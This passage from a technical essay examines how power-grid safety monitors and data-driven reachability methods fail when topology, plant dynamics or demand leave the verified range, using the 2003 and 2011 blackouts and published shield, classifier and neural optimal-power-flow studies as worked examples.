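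*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) builds such conditions into a constrained matrix zonotope, which gives tighter sets but takes longer to compute. Designers can also add known facts as constraints, such as that two variables do not directly affect each other. On a grid this could greatly reduce the data needed, but many such facts depend on the topology. If a newly closed line connects the two variables, the constraint excludes the true model.

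### What the theorem assumes

The matrix formed by stacking X₋ on U₋ must have full row rank, which requires at least as many independent records as states and inputs combined. Engineers can check this from the data, but records from ordinary operation may not meet the condition. For example, if a controller always sets u to a fixed multiple of x, the rows of U₋ are linear combinations of the rows of X₋. More such data cannot separate the effect of the control action from the system's own motion, so engineers have to add small test signals.

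The noise bound must also be true, because a bound that is too small can exclude the true model or leave no model at all. With a bound of 0.02 instead of 0.1, a must be at least 0.89 to fit the first scalar record and at most 0.88 to fit the second, so no value fits both. A bound that is too large enlarges the set of models and makes the monitor intervene too often. On a grid, w also includes any changes in demand that the model does not represent, so the bound is partly an assumption about how much customers' demand can change.

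Finally, all the records must come from one unchanged plant (the physical system under control), and that plant must still be in operation. The prediction step relaxes this requirement slightly. It allows a different model from the set at every time step, so it still covers a plant that varies, as long as the plant always matches some model in the set.

### What happens after the plant changes

Suppose a line opens and *a* jumps to 1.05. From x = 1, the state can now reach about 2.89 in ten steps, but the upper bound computed from the old records is still 1.0. A monitor using that bound, with an unsafe set that starts at 1.5, would leave the learned controller in charge even though the state could enter that set.

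New data may reveal the change. A transition from 2 to 2.1 requires a to be between 1.0 and 1.1, which does not overlap the old range, so no single a fits all three records. A transition from 0.2 to 0.21 in the same changed plant fits any a from 0.55 to 1.55, so it is consistent with the earlier records. A single transition is certain to reveal this change, whatever the disturbance, only if it starts from a state above about 1.33.

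Software can also hide the contradiction. If the data include the transition from 2 to 2.1, the unconstrained formula returns a range of about 0.875 to 0.942. This range looks normal, but it excludes the true value and gives a ten-step bound of only 1.32. The constrained version returns an empty set instead. A monitor that relies on fitted models should therefore run the exact consistency check even if it uses the faster formula for prediction.

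Continual updating does not solve this problem by itself. In *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026) compute a new set of models from each batch of data and intersect it with the old one. If the plant never changes, the set can only become more accurate. But after the jump to 1.05, the transition from 0.2 to 0.21 would leave the range at 0.85 to 0.90, so the new data would seem to confirm a wrong model. This is a limit on the method's use, not an error, because Zhang and colleagues state it for unchanging systems.

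### Nonlinear systems

Linear models describe a grid only near one operating point. Alanwar and colleagues' 2020 paper also covers nonlinear systems, provided they are Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, the next states from any two starting points differ by at most L times the distance between those points.

The method fits a linear model around the current operating point and measures the model's error at each recorded point, allowing for noise. The largest errors in each direction form a box, which the method adds to every prediction. This box only accounts for errors at the recorded points. To cover the gaps between them, the paper adds a further allowance of L·δ if every point in the region lies within a distance δ of a recorded point.

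That allowance can be slightly too small, because the proof evaluates the fitted model at the nearest record while the prediction evaluates it at the actual state. A cautious designer would add the size of the fitted model's slope to L before multiplying by δ.

Finding L and δ is harder. Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating L from the steepest slope between any two records and δ from the largest distance between a record and its nearest neighbour. Both estimates assume evenly spread data. The first can miss a steep stretch between records, and neither can reveal a region with no data. In their nonlinear test, a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, they leave out the L·δ term. The predicted sets still contain the true ones, but omitting the term removes the method's guarantee that they will.

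Filling the gaps in the data quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Sampling each variable at ten values takes 100 points for two variables and ten billion for ten. Even a small transmission network has more than ten variables, and operators cannot deliberately put the network into dangerous states to collect data.

### Tracking a plant that drifts

Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar (2025), in *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares*, let the set of models move. Their method updates the set after every measurement and gives old data less and less weight. In the scalar case, the set has a centre c and a half-width r, and a new transition from x to y changes them as follows:

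new c = c + K·(y − c·x)

new r = r·(1 − K·x)/√λ + 0.1·K

The gain K determines how much weight the new record gets, and is chosen to keep the set small. The forgetting factor λ is at most 1. Values below 1 enlarge the old set at each update, because the plant may have changed since the previous update. The final term allows for noise in the new record.

The method also needs a bound σ on how much any entry of A or B can change in one step. To predict k steps ahead, it widens every entry by k·σ, since no new measurements are available to correct the model. The proof holds only if the first set contains the true model and the data remain rich enough.

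Naderi and colleagues compare their method with the earlier batch method, which fits one fixed set of models to stored data:

| Test | Change in the plant | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated linear system, 5 states | Entries drift by up to 0.0003 a step | 0.92 | Online sets cover the true ones; batch sets do not |
| Simulated reactor, 2 states | None imposed | 0.96 | Online sets are smaller than batch sets |
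| Small robot car | None | 0.99 | Online sets are smaller than batch sets |
| The same car | 2 kg payload added | 0.99 | Online sets cover the motion; batch sets do not |

The first test shows that the batch method tolerates little change, since the drift over the 30 recorded steps adds up to at most 0.009 in any entry. The payload test is closest to a switching event, but its results are plots of reachable sets and do not include how long the method took to adapt.

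A line trip breaks the assumption of slow change. In the scalar example, the jump from at most 0.90 to 1.05 is at least 500 times the 0.0003 allowed per step in the drifting test. Suppose the online method starts from the range 0.85 to 0.91 with λ = 0.92, and the changed plant repeatedly produces the transition from 2 to 2.1. The first update moves the range only to about 0.876 to 0.945. The range does not include 1.05 until the eighth such record, and the predictions carry no guarantee before then.

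Raising σ to 0.15 would account for the jump, but the method would then allow a jump that large at every step. Starting from the exact range of 0.85 to 0.90, the ten-step bound would rise to about 92, compared with a true worst case of 2.89. Lowering λ also has limits. Naderi and colleagues warn that the calculation can diverge if λ is too low, and cite a usual range of 0.95 to 1. They recommend the approach for slowly varying systems and suggest that designers can ignore changes over a short prediction. Ignoring changes is reasonable for an ageing machine, but a breaker can open during even the shortest prediction.

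### A separate set of models for each mode

Piecewise-affine models suit abrupt changes better. They divide the system's behaviour into modes, each with its own linear equations. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis for Piecewise Affine Systems*, Xie, Betz and colleagues (2025) sort the records by mode and compute a separate matrix zonotope for each. At every step they split the reachable set along the boundaries between modes, move each piece forward using the models for its mode, and join the results in a hybrid zonotope, in which the multipliers of some vectors can only be −1 or 1.

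The method assumes that engineers know the boundaries and that the state alone determines the mode. This fits a relay that opens when the current passes a threshold or a generator that reaches its output limit, but not a line that a falling tree disconnects, since that can happen in any state.

For such events, a designer could drop the boundaries and move the whole set through every mode at every step. In the scalar example, one mode would have *a* between 0.85 and 0.90 and the other between 1.0 and 1.1. The ten-step bound would be about 4.2, which covers the true 2.89 and is far more useful than 92. The drawback is that the monitor always includes the outage in its predictions, as it would under the N-1 criterion.

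The main obstacle is a lack of data. Each mode needs its own sufficiently rich data, but most possible outages on a large network have never happened. Engineers could simulate them, but that would require the trusted physical model that the method was supposed to replace. Computing time is a second obstacle. Xie and colleagues find that it grows exponentially with the number of steps, even with two modes and two state variables.

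### Reachset conformance

The methods above start from a noise bound and find the models that fit the data. In reachset conformance, engineers instead choose a model and then enlarge its uncertainty until it covers the recorded behaviour.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reachset-conformant if, for every allowed starting state and input, its reachable outputs at each time step contain every output the real system could produce. Any safety limit that holds for the model's reachable sets therefore also holds for the real system.

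Nobody can test every case, so practical methods require only that the model cover a finite set of recorded tests. Among the models that do, they search for one with small reachable sets, because a model that allowed every behavior would be useless even though it was conformant.

In the scalar example, suppose engineers fix a at 0.875. The model then predicts 1.75 for the first record and 3.5 for the second, so a disturbance range of ±0.05 covers both. After the plant changes, the transition from 2 to 2.1 differs from the prediction by 0.35. Enlarging the range to ±0.35 makes the model cover all three records, but the ten-step bound from x = 1 becomes about 2.33, still below the true worst case of 2.89. The prediction error caused by a wrong value of a grows with the state, so a margin that was enough at x = 2 is too small at larger states.

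Covering the recorded behavior therefore does not guarantee covering everything the system can do. Lützow and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee for a model calibrated on data. In a simple version, if engineers enlarge the range just enough to cover 99 independent runs, the chance that a hundredth run under the same conditions falls outside it is at most 1%, because each of the hundred is equally likely to be the most extreme. The argument fails if a line opens before the next run, because the conditions have changed.

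When the plant changes, Lützow and colleagues recommend enlarging the uncertainty at once and recalibrating when new measurements arrive. This order is sensible, but engineers can calculate how much to enlarge the uncertainty only if they already know roughly how far a might jump. For example, the scalar model would need a range of ±0.625 to cover a = 1.05 for states up to 3.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks reachset conformance as weaker than trace and simulation conformance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each complete output history. Reachset conformance only requires the output at each moment to lie in the set predicted for that moment, which allows simpler models and smaller uncertainties.

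The difference matters for limits that include a duration. Suppose a relay trips after five seconds of high voltage. Each measured voltage might lie within the set predicted for that moment, even though no single model history keeps the voltage high for five seconds. Checking the model's individual histories would miss the trip. The designer should use the whole reachable sets or include the relay's timer among the outputs that the model must cover.

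Lützow and colleagues prove that conformant models of separate parts remain conformant when engineers connect them in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. This is useful for large networks because engineers can study each component separately. With ten components that each come in three versions, they would study 30 component models instead of 59,049 complete systems. But the statistical guarantee can weaken when models are combined. If each of ten models has a 1% chance of failing to cover a run, adding those chances guarantees only a 90% chance that the combined model covers it.

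### From small tests to a grid

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from small systems. The tests described above use a reactor, a robot car, and abstract systems with two or five state variables. Lützow and colleagues use a car's brake system. Xie and colleagues mention power systems as a motivation but do not test one.

Larger models need more data and more computation. A linear model with five states and one input has 30 unknown entries. A modest grid model with ten generators, four states per generator and ten inputs has 2,000. Fitting the grid model requires at least 50 independent records, and in practice many more, all from the same topology. With 100 records and a separate noise term for each state, the matrix zonotope is built from 4,000 matrices. If the state and input sets together have 250 vectors, one prediction step takes about two billion multiplications before any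 simplification.

The basic method also assumes that engineers can measure every state. Variants that allow for measurement noise also need a bound on the measurement error. A grid operator sees only some of the states inside generators and almost none inside customers' equipment. A state estimate that arrives every few minutes is too slow for voltage control.

Fitted models are therefore more practical for one inverter, one feeder or a small microgrid than for a whole transmission network. In these smaller systems, engineers can inject test signals, repeat the measurements in each switching position and store a set of models for each position. The monitor must still detect which set applies, as with stored certificates.

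## When the network's topology differs from the verified one

Stored models, certificates, and the factors used to calculate flows after an outage each apply to one topology, so all of them may become wrong at once when a breaker opens. The consequences depend on whether the monitor's network model follows the change, still describes the old network, or never included the relevant equipment.

| Situation | Assumption that fails | Effect on the monitor |
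|---|---|---|
| The monitor knows about the change | The verification covered this topology | Keeping the old recoverable set can hide danger; a cautious substitute raises false alarms |
| The monitor's model is stale | The model matches the network in service | An unreported outage usually hides danger; an unreported reconnection usually raises false alarms |
| The equipment was never in the model | The model is complete | Overloads on the missing equipment stay hidden; limits on the equipment around it may be too strict |

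### When the monitor knows about the change

If one of the three lines trips and the breaker report reaches the monitor at once, the monitor divides the transfer by two and correctly calculates that the remaining lines can carry 200 MW. It must still leave 30 MW free for the climb while the fallback responds and 40 MW for the time between checks. The recoverable set therefore ends at 170 MW and the trigger set at 130 MW.

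The usual transfer of 180 MW is already outside the recoverable set. If the transfer is climbing at its full rate, it will reach 210 MW before the fallback can halt it, which puts 105 MW on each of the two remaining lines. Accurate information does not help, because the transfer had to be lowered before the trip. To be sure that a trip leaves the grid in a recoverable state, the designer has to keep the transfer at or below 170 MW while all three lines are in service.

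The monitor may also have no certificate for the remaining network, even when it has identified which line is out. Losing a line can make disturbances grow faster. In the one-variable example, raising the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.2 halved the recoverable set.

Learned controllers that switch equipment regularly cause this problem because they change the topology themselves. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) counts 203 switching actions on a test grid with only 14 substations, after removing mirror-image duplicates. Two consecutive actions allow up to about 20,000 combinations. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) lists 73,357 single actions for a larger grid adapted from a 118-bus system. Damare and colleagues needed three certificates for their microgrid. Deriving one for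 every topology that a switching controller could create is impractical, so most of its possible actions lead to unverified networks.

### When the model is stale

Now suppose the same line trips but the monitor's model still contains all three. At a transfer of 180 MW, the monitor's figures differ from the real ones as follows:

| | Monitor's model, three lines | Actual network, two lines |
|---|---|---|
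| Flow on each line now | 60 MW | 90 MW |
| Flow on each remaining line after the next outage | 90 MW | 180 MW |
| N-1 limit on the transfer | 200 MW | 100 MW |

The transfer is 80 MW above the N-1 limit, but the monitor reports that the grid is secure with 20 MW to spare. The next trip would put 180 MW on a line rated at 100 MW. No line is overloaded yet, so an ordinary loading alarm would not go off either.

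Using measured line flows reduces the error but does not remove it. The monitor would start from the correct 90 MW on each line. If its outage factors still moved half of a lost line's flow to each of two others, it would predict 135 MW on the remaining line after the next outage. That is enough to raise an alarm, although the true figure is 180 MW. At a total flow of 120 MW, the same monitor would predict 90 MW and raise no alarm, although the next outage would put all 120 MW on the last line. With measured flows and old outage factors, the monitor's N-1 limit is about 133 MW instead of 100 MW.

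The error usually reverses when a line returns to service and the monitor is not updated. The monitor then enforces a 100 MW limit on a network that can securely carry 200 MW, so it would intervene unnecessarily at the usual 180 MW. But an unreported reconnection can also leave the monitor's limit too high. In the earlier example of a low-reactance line that joins two others, closing the new line lowers the N-1 limit from 100 to 90 MW. A monitor still using the old limit would wrongly accept 95 MW.

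The monitor's topology will sometimes be out of date even when every program works. If the state estimator runs every five minutes and the monitor every ten seconds, the monitor can make 30 decisions before the next estimate arrives. Reporting failures can extend this delay to hours.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in the Ohio territory of the utility FirstEnergy hit an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. MISO, the regional organisation responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's reliability, had a state estimator that should have shown the danger. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains how one line outside FirstEnergy's network contributed to the estimator's failure.

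At 14:02, the 345 kV line from Stuart to Atlanta, which belonged to a neighbouring utility, touched a tree and tripped. MISO's estimator did not receive the line's new status, so its model still had the line in service. If the assumed topology is wrong, there may be no voltages and flows that fit the measurements, in which case the estimator finds no solution.

MISO's operators had already noticed at 12:15 that the estimator's result was incorrect, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin. The estimator could not assess the grid for most of the period from 12:37 to 15:34. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, attributes this to human error combined with the Stuart-Atlanta outage. MISO could not fully identify FirstEnergy's condition until 16:04. Less than two minutes later, another important 345 kV line tripped, and the blackout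 spread beyond Ohio within minutes.

In the investigators' simulations, losing the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The outage mattered only because it helped stop the estimator from working. A designer therefore cannot choose the essential breaker reports solely by how much power each line carries towards the protected area.

An estimator that fails to solve is safer than one that produces a plausible wrong answer, because the failure is visible. That advantage disappears if the monitor keeps using the last good solution without warning the operators. Something similar happened in FirstEnergy's control room after its main computers failed. Paper charts continued to scroll, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. The alarm software had stopped at about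 14:14, and the operators did not realise this for over an hour. When neighbouring organisations phoned to report trouble, the operators relied on their outdated information and discounted the reports.

FirstEnergy had also lost a large generator, Eastlake 5, at 13:31, and then its Harding-Chamberlin line at 15:05. It ran no contingency analysis after either event, in the second case partly because it did not know that the line was out. Investigators later ran one for the network as it stood at 15:05 and found single outages that would have loaded other lines beyond their emergency ratings. All of these overloads disappeared when they put Eastlake 5 back into the model, so a contingency program that still showed the generator in service would have missed them.

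Utilities reported equipment outages through a common data system, but the rules set no deadline. Some reported a change immediately, while others sent an update once a day. If a monitor depends on a neighbour's data, its specification includes the longest permitted reporting delay, because its model may be wrong for that long without anyone breaking a rule.

### Equipment that was never in the model

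An up-to-date model can still be incomplete. Suppose a weak lower-voltage path runs alongside the three lines from A to B, with five times the reactance of each line and a rating of 15 MW. The monitor's model omits this path because it carries so little power. Each main line carries five sixteenths of the transfer and the weak path carries one sixteenth, so when the transfer is 180 MW, the weak path carries about 11 MW.

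If a main line trips, the weak path's share of the transfer rises to one eleventh. At 180 MW, that is about 16 MW, which exceeds the path's 15 MW rating. The N-1 limit is therefore 165 MW, but the monitor still uses a limit of 200 MW and accepts the 180 MW transfer.

The same omission makes the monitor too strict about the main lines. It calculates that each remaining line would carry 90 MW after the trip, but the weak path takes some of the load, so each would carry only about 82 MW. If the owner raised the weak path's rating enough, the N-1 limit would be 220 MW, and the monitor would give false alarms between 200 and 220 MW. One missing element can therefore make the monitor miss unsafe states or give false alarms, depending on which limit the grid reaches first.

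### The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

A lower-voltage network of this kind was central to a blackout that cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California in 2011. In their joint inquiry, FERC and NERC (2012) trace the blackout to the loss of a single 500 kV line from Hassayampa to North Gila in Arizona. The grid should have withstood that loss. The line had tripped several times before, most recently two months earlier, without causing a cascade.

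The line was carrying 1,391 MW when it tripped on 8 September. About 12% of that flow, roughly 167 MW, moved to transformers connecting a 230 kV network to the 92 kV network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in south-eastern California. This overloaded the transformers, and two at the Coachella Valley substation tripped within 40 seconds. Their emergency rating was 110% of normal and their relays acted at 127%, which left operators almost no time to respond. The whole disturbance lasted 11 minutes.

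The affected operators did not treat the 92 kV network as part of the main grid, partly because its voltage was below 100 kV, the usual threshold. Some earlier studies had indicated that it mattered, since it ran in parallel with major high-voltage routes. "Not in the model" meant something different at each organisation:

| Organisation | What its studies contained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
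| Imperial Irrigation District | Its own 92 kV network | Current data from outside: the study had over 600 MW of generation running that was out for maintenance |
| Arizona Public Service, owner of the 500 kV line | The 92 kV network in its seasonal model | Any study of that network under the next day's conditions |
| The other affected transmission operators | Their own main networks | The 92 kV network in next-day studies |
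| WECC, the regional reliability coordinator | The Coachella Valley transformers | Alarms for those transformers, and accurate figures for power exchanged between areas |

The Imperial Irrigation District's study also assumed a flow of 1,118 MW on the Arizona line, 273 MW less than the line carried that day. The study concluded that losing the line would not load the transformers to their trip point. WECC's study reached the same wrong conclusion, but when WECC reran it after the event with the actual exchanges between areas, the calculated load on the transformers exceeded that point.

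These findings show that adding the missing equipment to the model is only part of the remedy. The model also needs the equipment's relay settings and up-to-date data for the surrounding network, and the monitor has to check the equipment's limits. The same was needed for the Ernestinovo coupler in the European grid split of 2021.

The model should also include automatic protection schemes, because they can change the topology. The final stage of the 2011 cascade began when a scheme at the San Onofre nuclear station detected excessive flow and separated San Diego's network from the one to the north. Both reactors at the station shut down and San Diego lost all power. None of the organisations involved, including the scheme's owner, had studied how its operation would affect the wider grid. A monitor that leaves out such a scheme will predict flows after a line trip using a topology that the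 scheme can change within seconds.

### A shield tested with forced outages

Researchers can create topology changes in the Grid2Op simulator. It calculates power flows step by step, usually at five-minute intervals, and ends an episode early if the grid collapses. The *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions used it between 2019 and 2023. In the largest of the three test grids that Dogoulis and Cordy use, a simulated opponent can disconnect up to three lines at each step.

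Malik used Grid2Op for the outage test mentioned earlier, in which a one-step monitor, or "safety shield", supervises a controller that can only open a line or do nothing. The shield substitutes doing nothing for any action that would take the highest loading ratio above 0.98. The table adds how often it did so. The figures are averages over 20 episodes on a 14-bus grid, with a limit of 200 steps:

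| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading ratio | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield can reject the controller's actions, but it can't prevent a line from tripping. Suppose the three-line network carries 230 MW when one line trips, leaving the other two at a loading ratio of 1.15. If the controller proposes opening another line, the shield correctly rejects the action and does nothing instead, so the ratio stays at 1.15. The rejection prevents a worse overload, but no command on the list can remove the existing one, although a fallback that lowered the transfer could.

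The shield rejected an action only once in every four episodes, so the two-level policy must have done better mostly because of the actions it chose, rather than because of the shield. It may have opened fewer lines, since its only other option was to wait. The stress test didn't include a controller that always does nothing, so we can't tell whether this explains the improvement. In Zetto and colleagues' tests on a 14-bus grid without forced outages, such a controller survived 847 steps on average, about four times Malik's limit.

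On a larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps. The learned policy alone had an average peak of 0.88, and the version with only the shield had 0.91. That comparison provides no evidence that the shield helped.

Besides the placeholder text, the preprint has inconsistencies. The 0.98 threshold and the do-nothing fallback appear in the appendix, but the main text gives a threshold of 1.0 and describes a search for a similar safe action. The larger grid is said to have 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines and transformers in total.

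Even a careful version of this experiment would have tested only changes already reflected in the monitor's model. The shield used the simulator's own model, so its prediction started from a network with the failed line already out. A test of stale models would keep that line in service in the shield's model for a few steps after it failed. On the three-line network at 180 MW, with one line already out, a shield with a stale model would predict 90 MW on each of two lines after another line is opened. It would approve the action at a predicted ratio of 0.9, but the one remaining line would carry 180 MW.

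### Learned classifiers on unfamiliar topologies

The shield's forward simulation covers line loading. Checking whether generators stay synchronized after a fault takes much longer. A faster alternative is a security classifier, a model trained on simulated cases to label an operating state as secure or insecure. In *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge, 2024), a full simulation of one contingency on a 68-bus network took about 19.6 seconds, while the classifier assessed 22 contingencies in 87 milliseconds.

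They tested the classifier and several older kinds on 22 topologies, 21 of which were in the training data. Their measure was the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two fractions. Recall is the share of insecure states that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The formula gives recall more weight because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The new classifier averaged about 0.95 across all the topologies, compared with 0.85 for a support vector machine and 0.74 for a decision tree. Most of the methods, though, scored far lower on the topology missing from the training data than on the others.

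An average score across topologies can hide a classifier's failure on one of them. A hypothetical classifier that scores 0.97 on each of 21 familiar topologies and 0.50 on an unfamiliar one still averages 0.95. If an unexpected outage puts the network in the unfamiliar topology, the relevant score is 0.50.

Za'ter and colleagues respond by using a similarity index to decide when to retrain the classifier. They summarise each topology by its singular values, a list of numbers computed from a matrix that describes the network. They then average the distances between a new topology's list and those in the training set. If the average exceeds a threshold, which they set at 16 for this network, they retrain the classifier. With this step, the very low score disappeared, and the scores on the other topologies changed only slightly.

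The index is a sensible warning but has weaknesses as a safety check. The researchers tuned the threshold on one network and tested it with a single unseen topology. A new topology could have a moderate average distance from the training set without closely resembling anything in it. Renumbering the buses also leaves the singular values unchanged, so two outages in different places can look identical even if only one of them threatens a large town. The index also needs the correct topology. If the monitor still lists all three lines as in service, it will compare the old network with the training data and find a perfect match.

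Retraining also takes time. Simulating 1,000 operating states with 22 contingencies each, at 19.6 seconds per simulation, takes about 120 hours of computing. Many processors can share the work, but the monitor still needs another way to detect unsafe states until the new classifier is ready.

Newer methods give the learned model the topology as an input. Dogoulis and Cordy represent the grid as a graph and remove a line from the graph when it disconnects. Their neural network predicts the highest loading ratio after each possible action, and the controller considers only the actions with the lowest predictions. This lets the model respond to an outage without retraining, provided the breaker reports are right. But the predictions have no error bound, so the earlier objection to relying on risk estimates applies here.

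Their tests used five unseen episodes on each grid, and they did not reserve any topologies for testing. On the largest grid, the one with forced disconnections, their controller survived an average of 435 of 2,017 steps, compared with 113 for a standard learned policy. These figures measure the controller's performance, which could be this good if the model predicted accurately in familiar networks but failed badly in a few unfamiliar ones. To justify using such a predictor in a monitor, engineers would have to exclude whole topologies from training and report how often it classifies an overloaded state as safe in the worst of those topologies.

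## When demand leaves the verified range

A certificate covers a stated range of demand as well as a stated topology. Albustami and colleagues' certificates, for example, covered only loads within about 1% of a forecast ramp. Demand can leave such a range in four ways, and a monitor that checks only total megawatts will detect only the first.

| Departure | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
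| Larger load | A heatwave pushes demand above every value studied | The fallback's reach, because the extra load uses up reserve generation |
| Load in other places | A factory closes in one town and a data centre opens in another | The calculated split of flows between lines |
| A different power factor or response to voltage | Air conditioners replace electric heaters | The unsafe set, if it leaves out voltage collapse, and the load model |
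| Faster or more correlated changes | Thousands of devices react to the same signal | The assumed range of disturbances |

A larger load can invalidate the verification without changing any line flow. Suppose demand in B rises by 60 MW and B's generators cover all of it. The transfer from A stays at 180 MW, but if those generators had 80 MW in reserve, they now have 20 MW. That would offset a climb of 2 MW a second for only ten seconds, so the fallback can no longer do what the verification assumed.

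Moving load within the network can violate the N-1 criterion even if total demand stays the same. Suppose 60 MW of the 180 MW moves from B to a substation halfway along one of the three lines. The half of that line nearer to A now carries 80 MW, and the other two lines carry 50 MW each. If one of those two lines trips, the flow on the loaded half rises to 105 MW, above its 100 MW rating. A monitor that divides total demand by the number of remaining lines would calculate only 90 MW. One that applies outage factors to measured flows would correctly calculate 105 MW, because the factors depend on the topology and not on where the load is.

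Correlation matters because independent changes mostly cancel. If 100 customers each raise or lower their demand by 1 MW at random, the total typically changes by about 10 MW. If they all react to the same event in the same direction, it changes by 100 MW. A disturbance bound taken from years of independent behaviour would then be ten times too small, even though no customer's demand has changed by more than before.

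### A voltage limit that the line ratings miss

A change in power factor can make a previously irrelevant limit relevant. The power factor, cos φ, is the ratio of active power to apparent power, which combines active and reactive power. A load with a lagging power factor, such as a motor, absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage.

Suppose A holds its voltage at E and feeds a load in B through a reactance X. The load draws active power P and reactive power Q = P tan φ, whatever the voltage. The voltage V in B must then satisfy

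V⁴ + (2QX − E²)V² + X²(P² + Q²) = 0

This is a quadratic equation in V². It has a solution only if E² − 2QX is at least 2X√(P² + Q²), which gives the largest possible transfer:

P_max = E²/(2X) × cos φ / (1 + sin φ)

Above this value, no voltage satisfies the equation. As the voltage falls, the load draws more current to keep its power constant, and the extra current lowers the voltage further. This voltage collapse continues until some equipment disconnects.

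Each of the three lines has a reactance of 0.3 per unit, so X is 0.1 with all of them in service and 0.15 after one outage. With E at 1.0 per unit, the limits are:

| Load in B | Three lines | Two lines | One line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power factor 1.0 | 500 MW | 333 MW | 167 MW |
| Power factor 0.95 lagging | 362 MW | 241 MW | 121 MW |
| Power factor 0.85 lagging | 278 MW | 186 MW | 93 MW |
| Line ratings, for comparison | 300 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW |

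At a power factor of 1.0 or 0.95, the ratings are the tighter limit and the monitor can ignore collapse. At 0.85, collapse becomes the tighter limit. A monitor that checks only the ratings accepts a transfer of 190 MW, because two lines can carry 200 MW, but if a line then trips, the grid has no steady state. Even at the usual 180 MW, where a steady state exists after the outage, the voltage in B would be about 0.66 per unit, at which many motors would stall.

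The example assumes that the lines have no losses and that B has no capacitors or generators supporting its voltage. It also gives ratings in megawatts, while real ratings limit current. At a power factor of 0.85, 190 MW is about 224 MVA, so a monitor with a 200 MVA limit for two lines would already have reached that limit at 170 MW. Collapse can still come first on longer lines. With a third more reactance, the collapse limit after one outage is 139 MW, well below 170 MW.

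A minimum voltage limit would have helped too, since the voltage in B is only 0.83 per unit before the outage. But operators usually install capacitors to correct such a low voltage. Capacitors raise the collapse limit and also keep the voltage closer to normal as the grid approaches that limit, so the voltage band gives less warning.

The assumption of constant power matters most. If the load in B consisted of plain heaters, whose consumption falls with the square of the voltage, the grid would settle after the outage at about 0.76 per unit, with the load drawing 157 MW instead of 190 MW. Over several minutes, though, transformers that adjust their taps to restore customers' voltage also restore the load, so even heaters can behave like the constant-power load in the formula. A certificate therefore has to specify how demand responds to voltage, and over what period.

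### Proofs over a box of loads

Research on neural networks for optimal power flow is unusually precise about its demand range. Optimal power flow is the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within all limits. A trained neural network can approximate the answer much faster, but its output may break a limit for an untested combination of loads.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) look for an upper bound on the worst violation over a box of loads, where each load's active and reactive demand can vary independently between 60% and 100% of nominal. The box therefore covers some changes in power factor. For example, a load with a nominal power factor of 0.85 can range from about 0.70 to 0.94.

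The exact method turns the neural network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each neuron outputs z if its input z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z lies between a negative lower bound L and a positive upper bound H, a binary variable b and four inequalities reproduce this:

output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ H·b, output ≤ z − L·(1 − b)

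The output has to be 0 when b = 0 and z when b = 1. A solver then searches the whole box for the loads that cause the largest violation. The answer is exact, but each neuron whose b could be either 0 or 1 may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons allow about a billion. The nonlinear power-flow equations make the search even harder.

Giraud and colleagues instead use branch-and-bound. The program bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines, which quickly gives a usually loose upper bound on the violation. It then splits a neuron's range, for example at zero, bounds each part separately and repeats. Since the program can only check whether the violation stays below a given threshold, they run it inside a binary search. They lower the upper bound each time the program proves a threshold, and keep the last proven one if it finds a counterexample or times out. The reported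 value is therefore always valid, though it may be far above the true worst case.

They tested four grids, with ordinary training and with training that penalises the worst-case ceiling. These are the voltage results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus, in per unit:

| Grid | Worst violation in 5,000 test cases, worst-case training | Proven ceiling, worst-case training | Proven ceiling, ordinary training |
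|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.13 | 3.44 |
| 118 buses | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| 300 buses | 0.08 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 | 0.35 | 53.0 |

Worst-case training helps, but on the 793-bus grid the true worst violation after training still lies between 0.05 and 0.35 per unit. A violation of 0.35 would be more than three times the width of a band from 0.95 to 1.05, so "verified" here means that the violation has an upper bound, not that the network is safe. The best result is on the 57-bus grid, where the upper bound on line-flow violations is zero.

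A second gap between the proof and the grid is that the ceilings apply to the voltages the neural network predicts, which do not exactly match the demand it was given. On the 793-bus grid, the mismatch at individual loads averaged about 15% for active power and 28% for reactive power. The real grid has to serve the real demand, so its voltages and flows will differ from the verified ones. Another type of neural network avoids the mismatch by predicting only generator settings and leaving the rest to a power-flow program, but the method can't verify line flows through that program.

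Nothing follows for loads outside the box, because the program uses the edges of the box to decide what each neuron can do. Take a toy network that sets generation equal to

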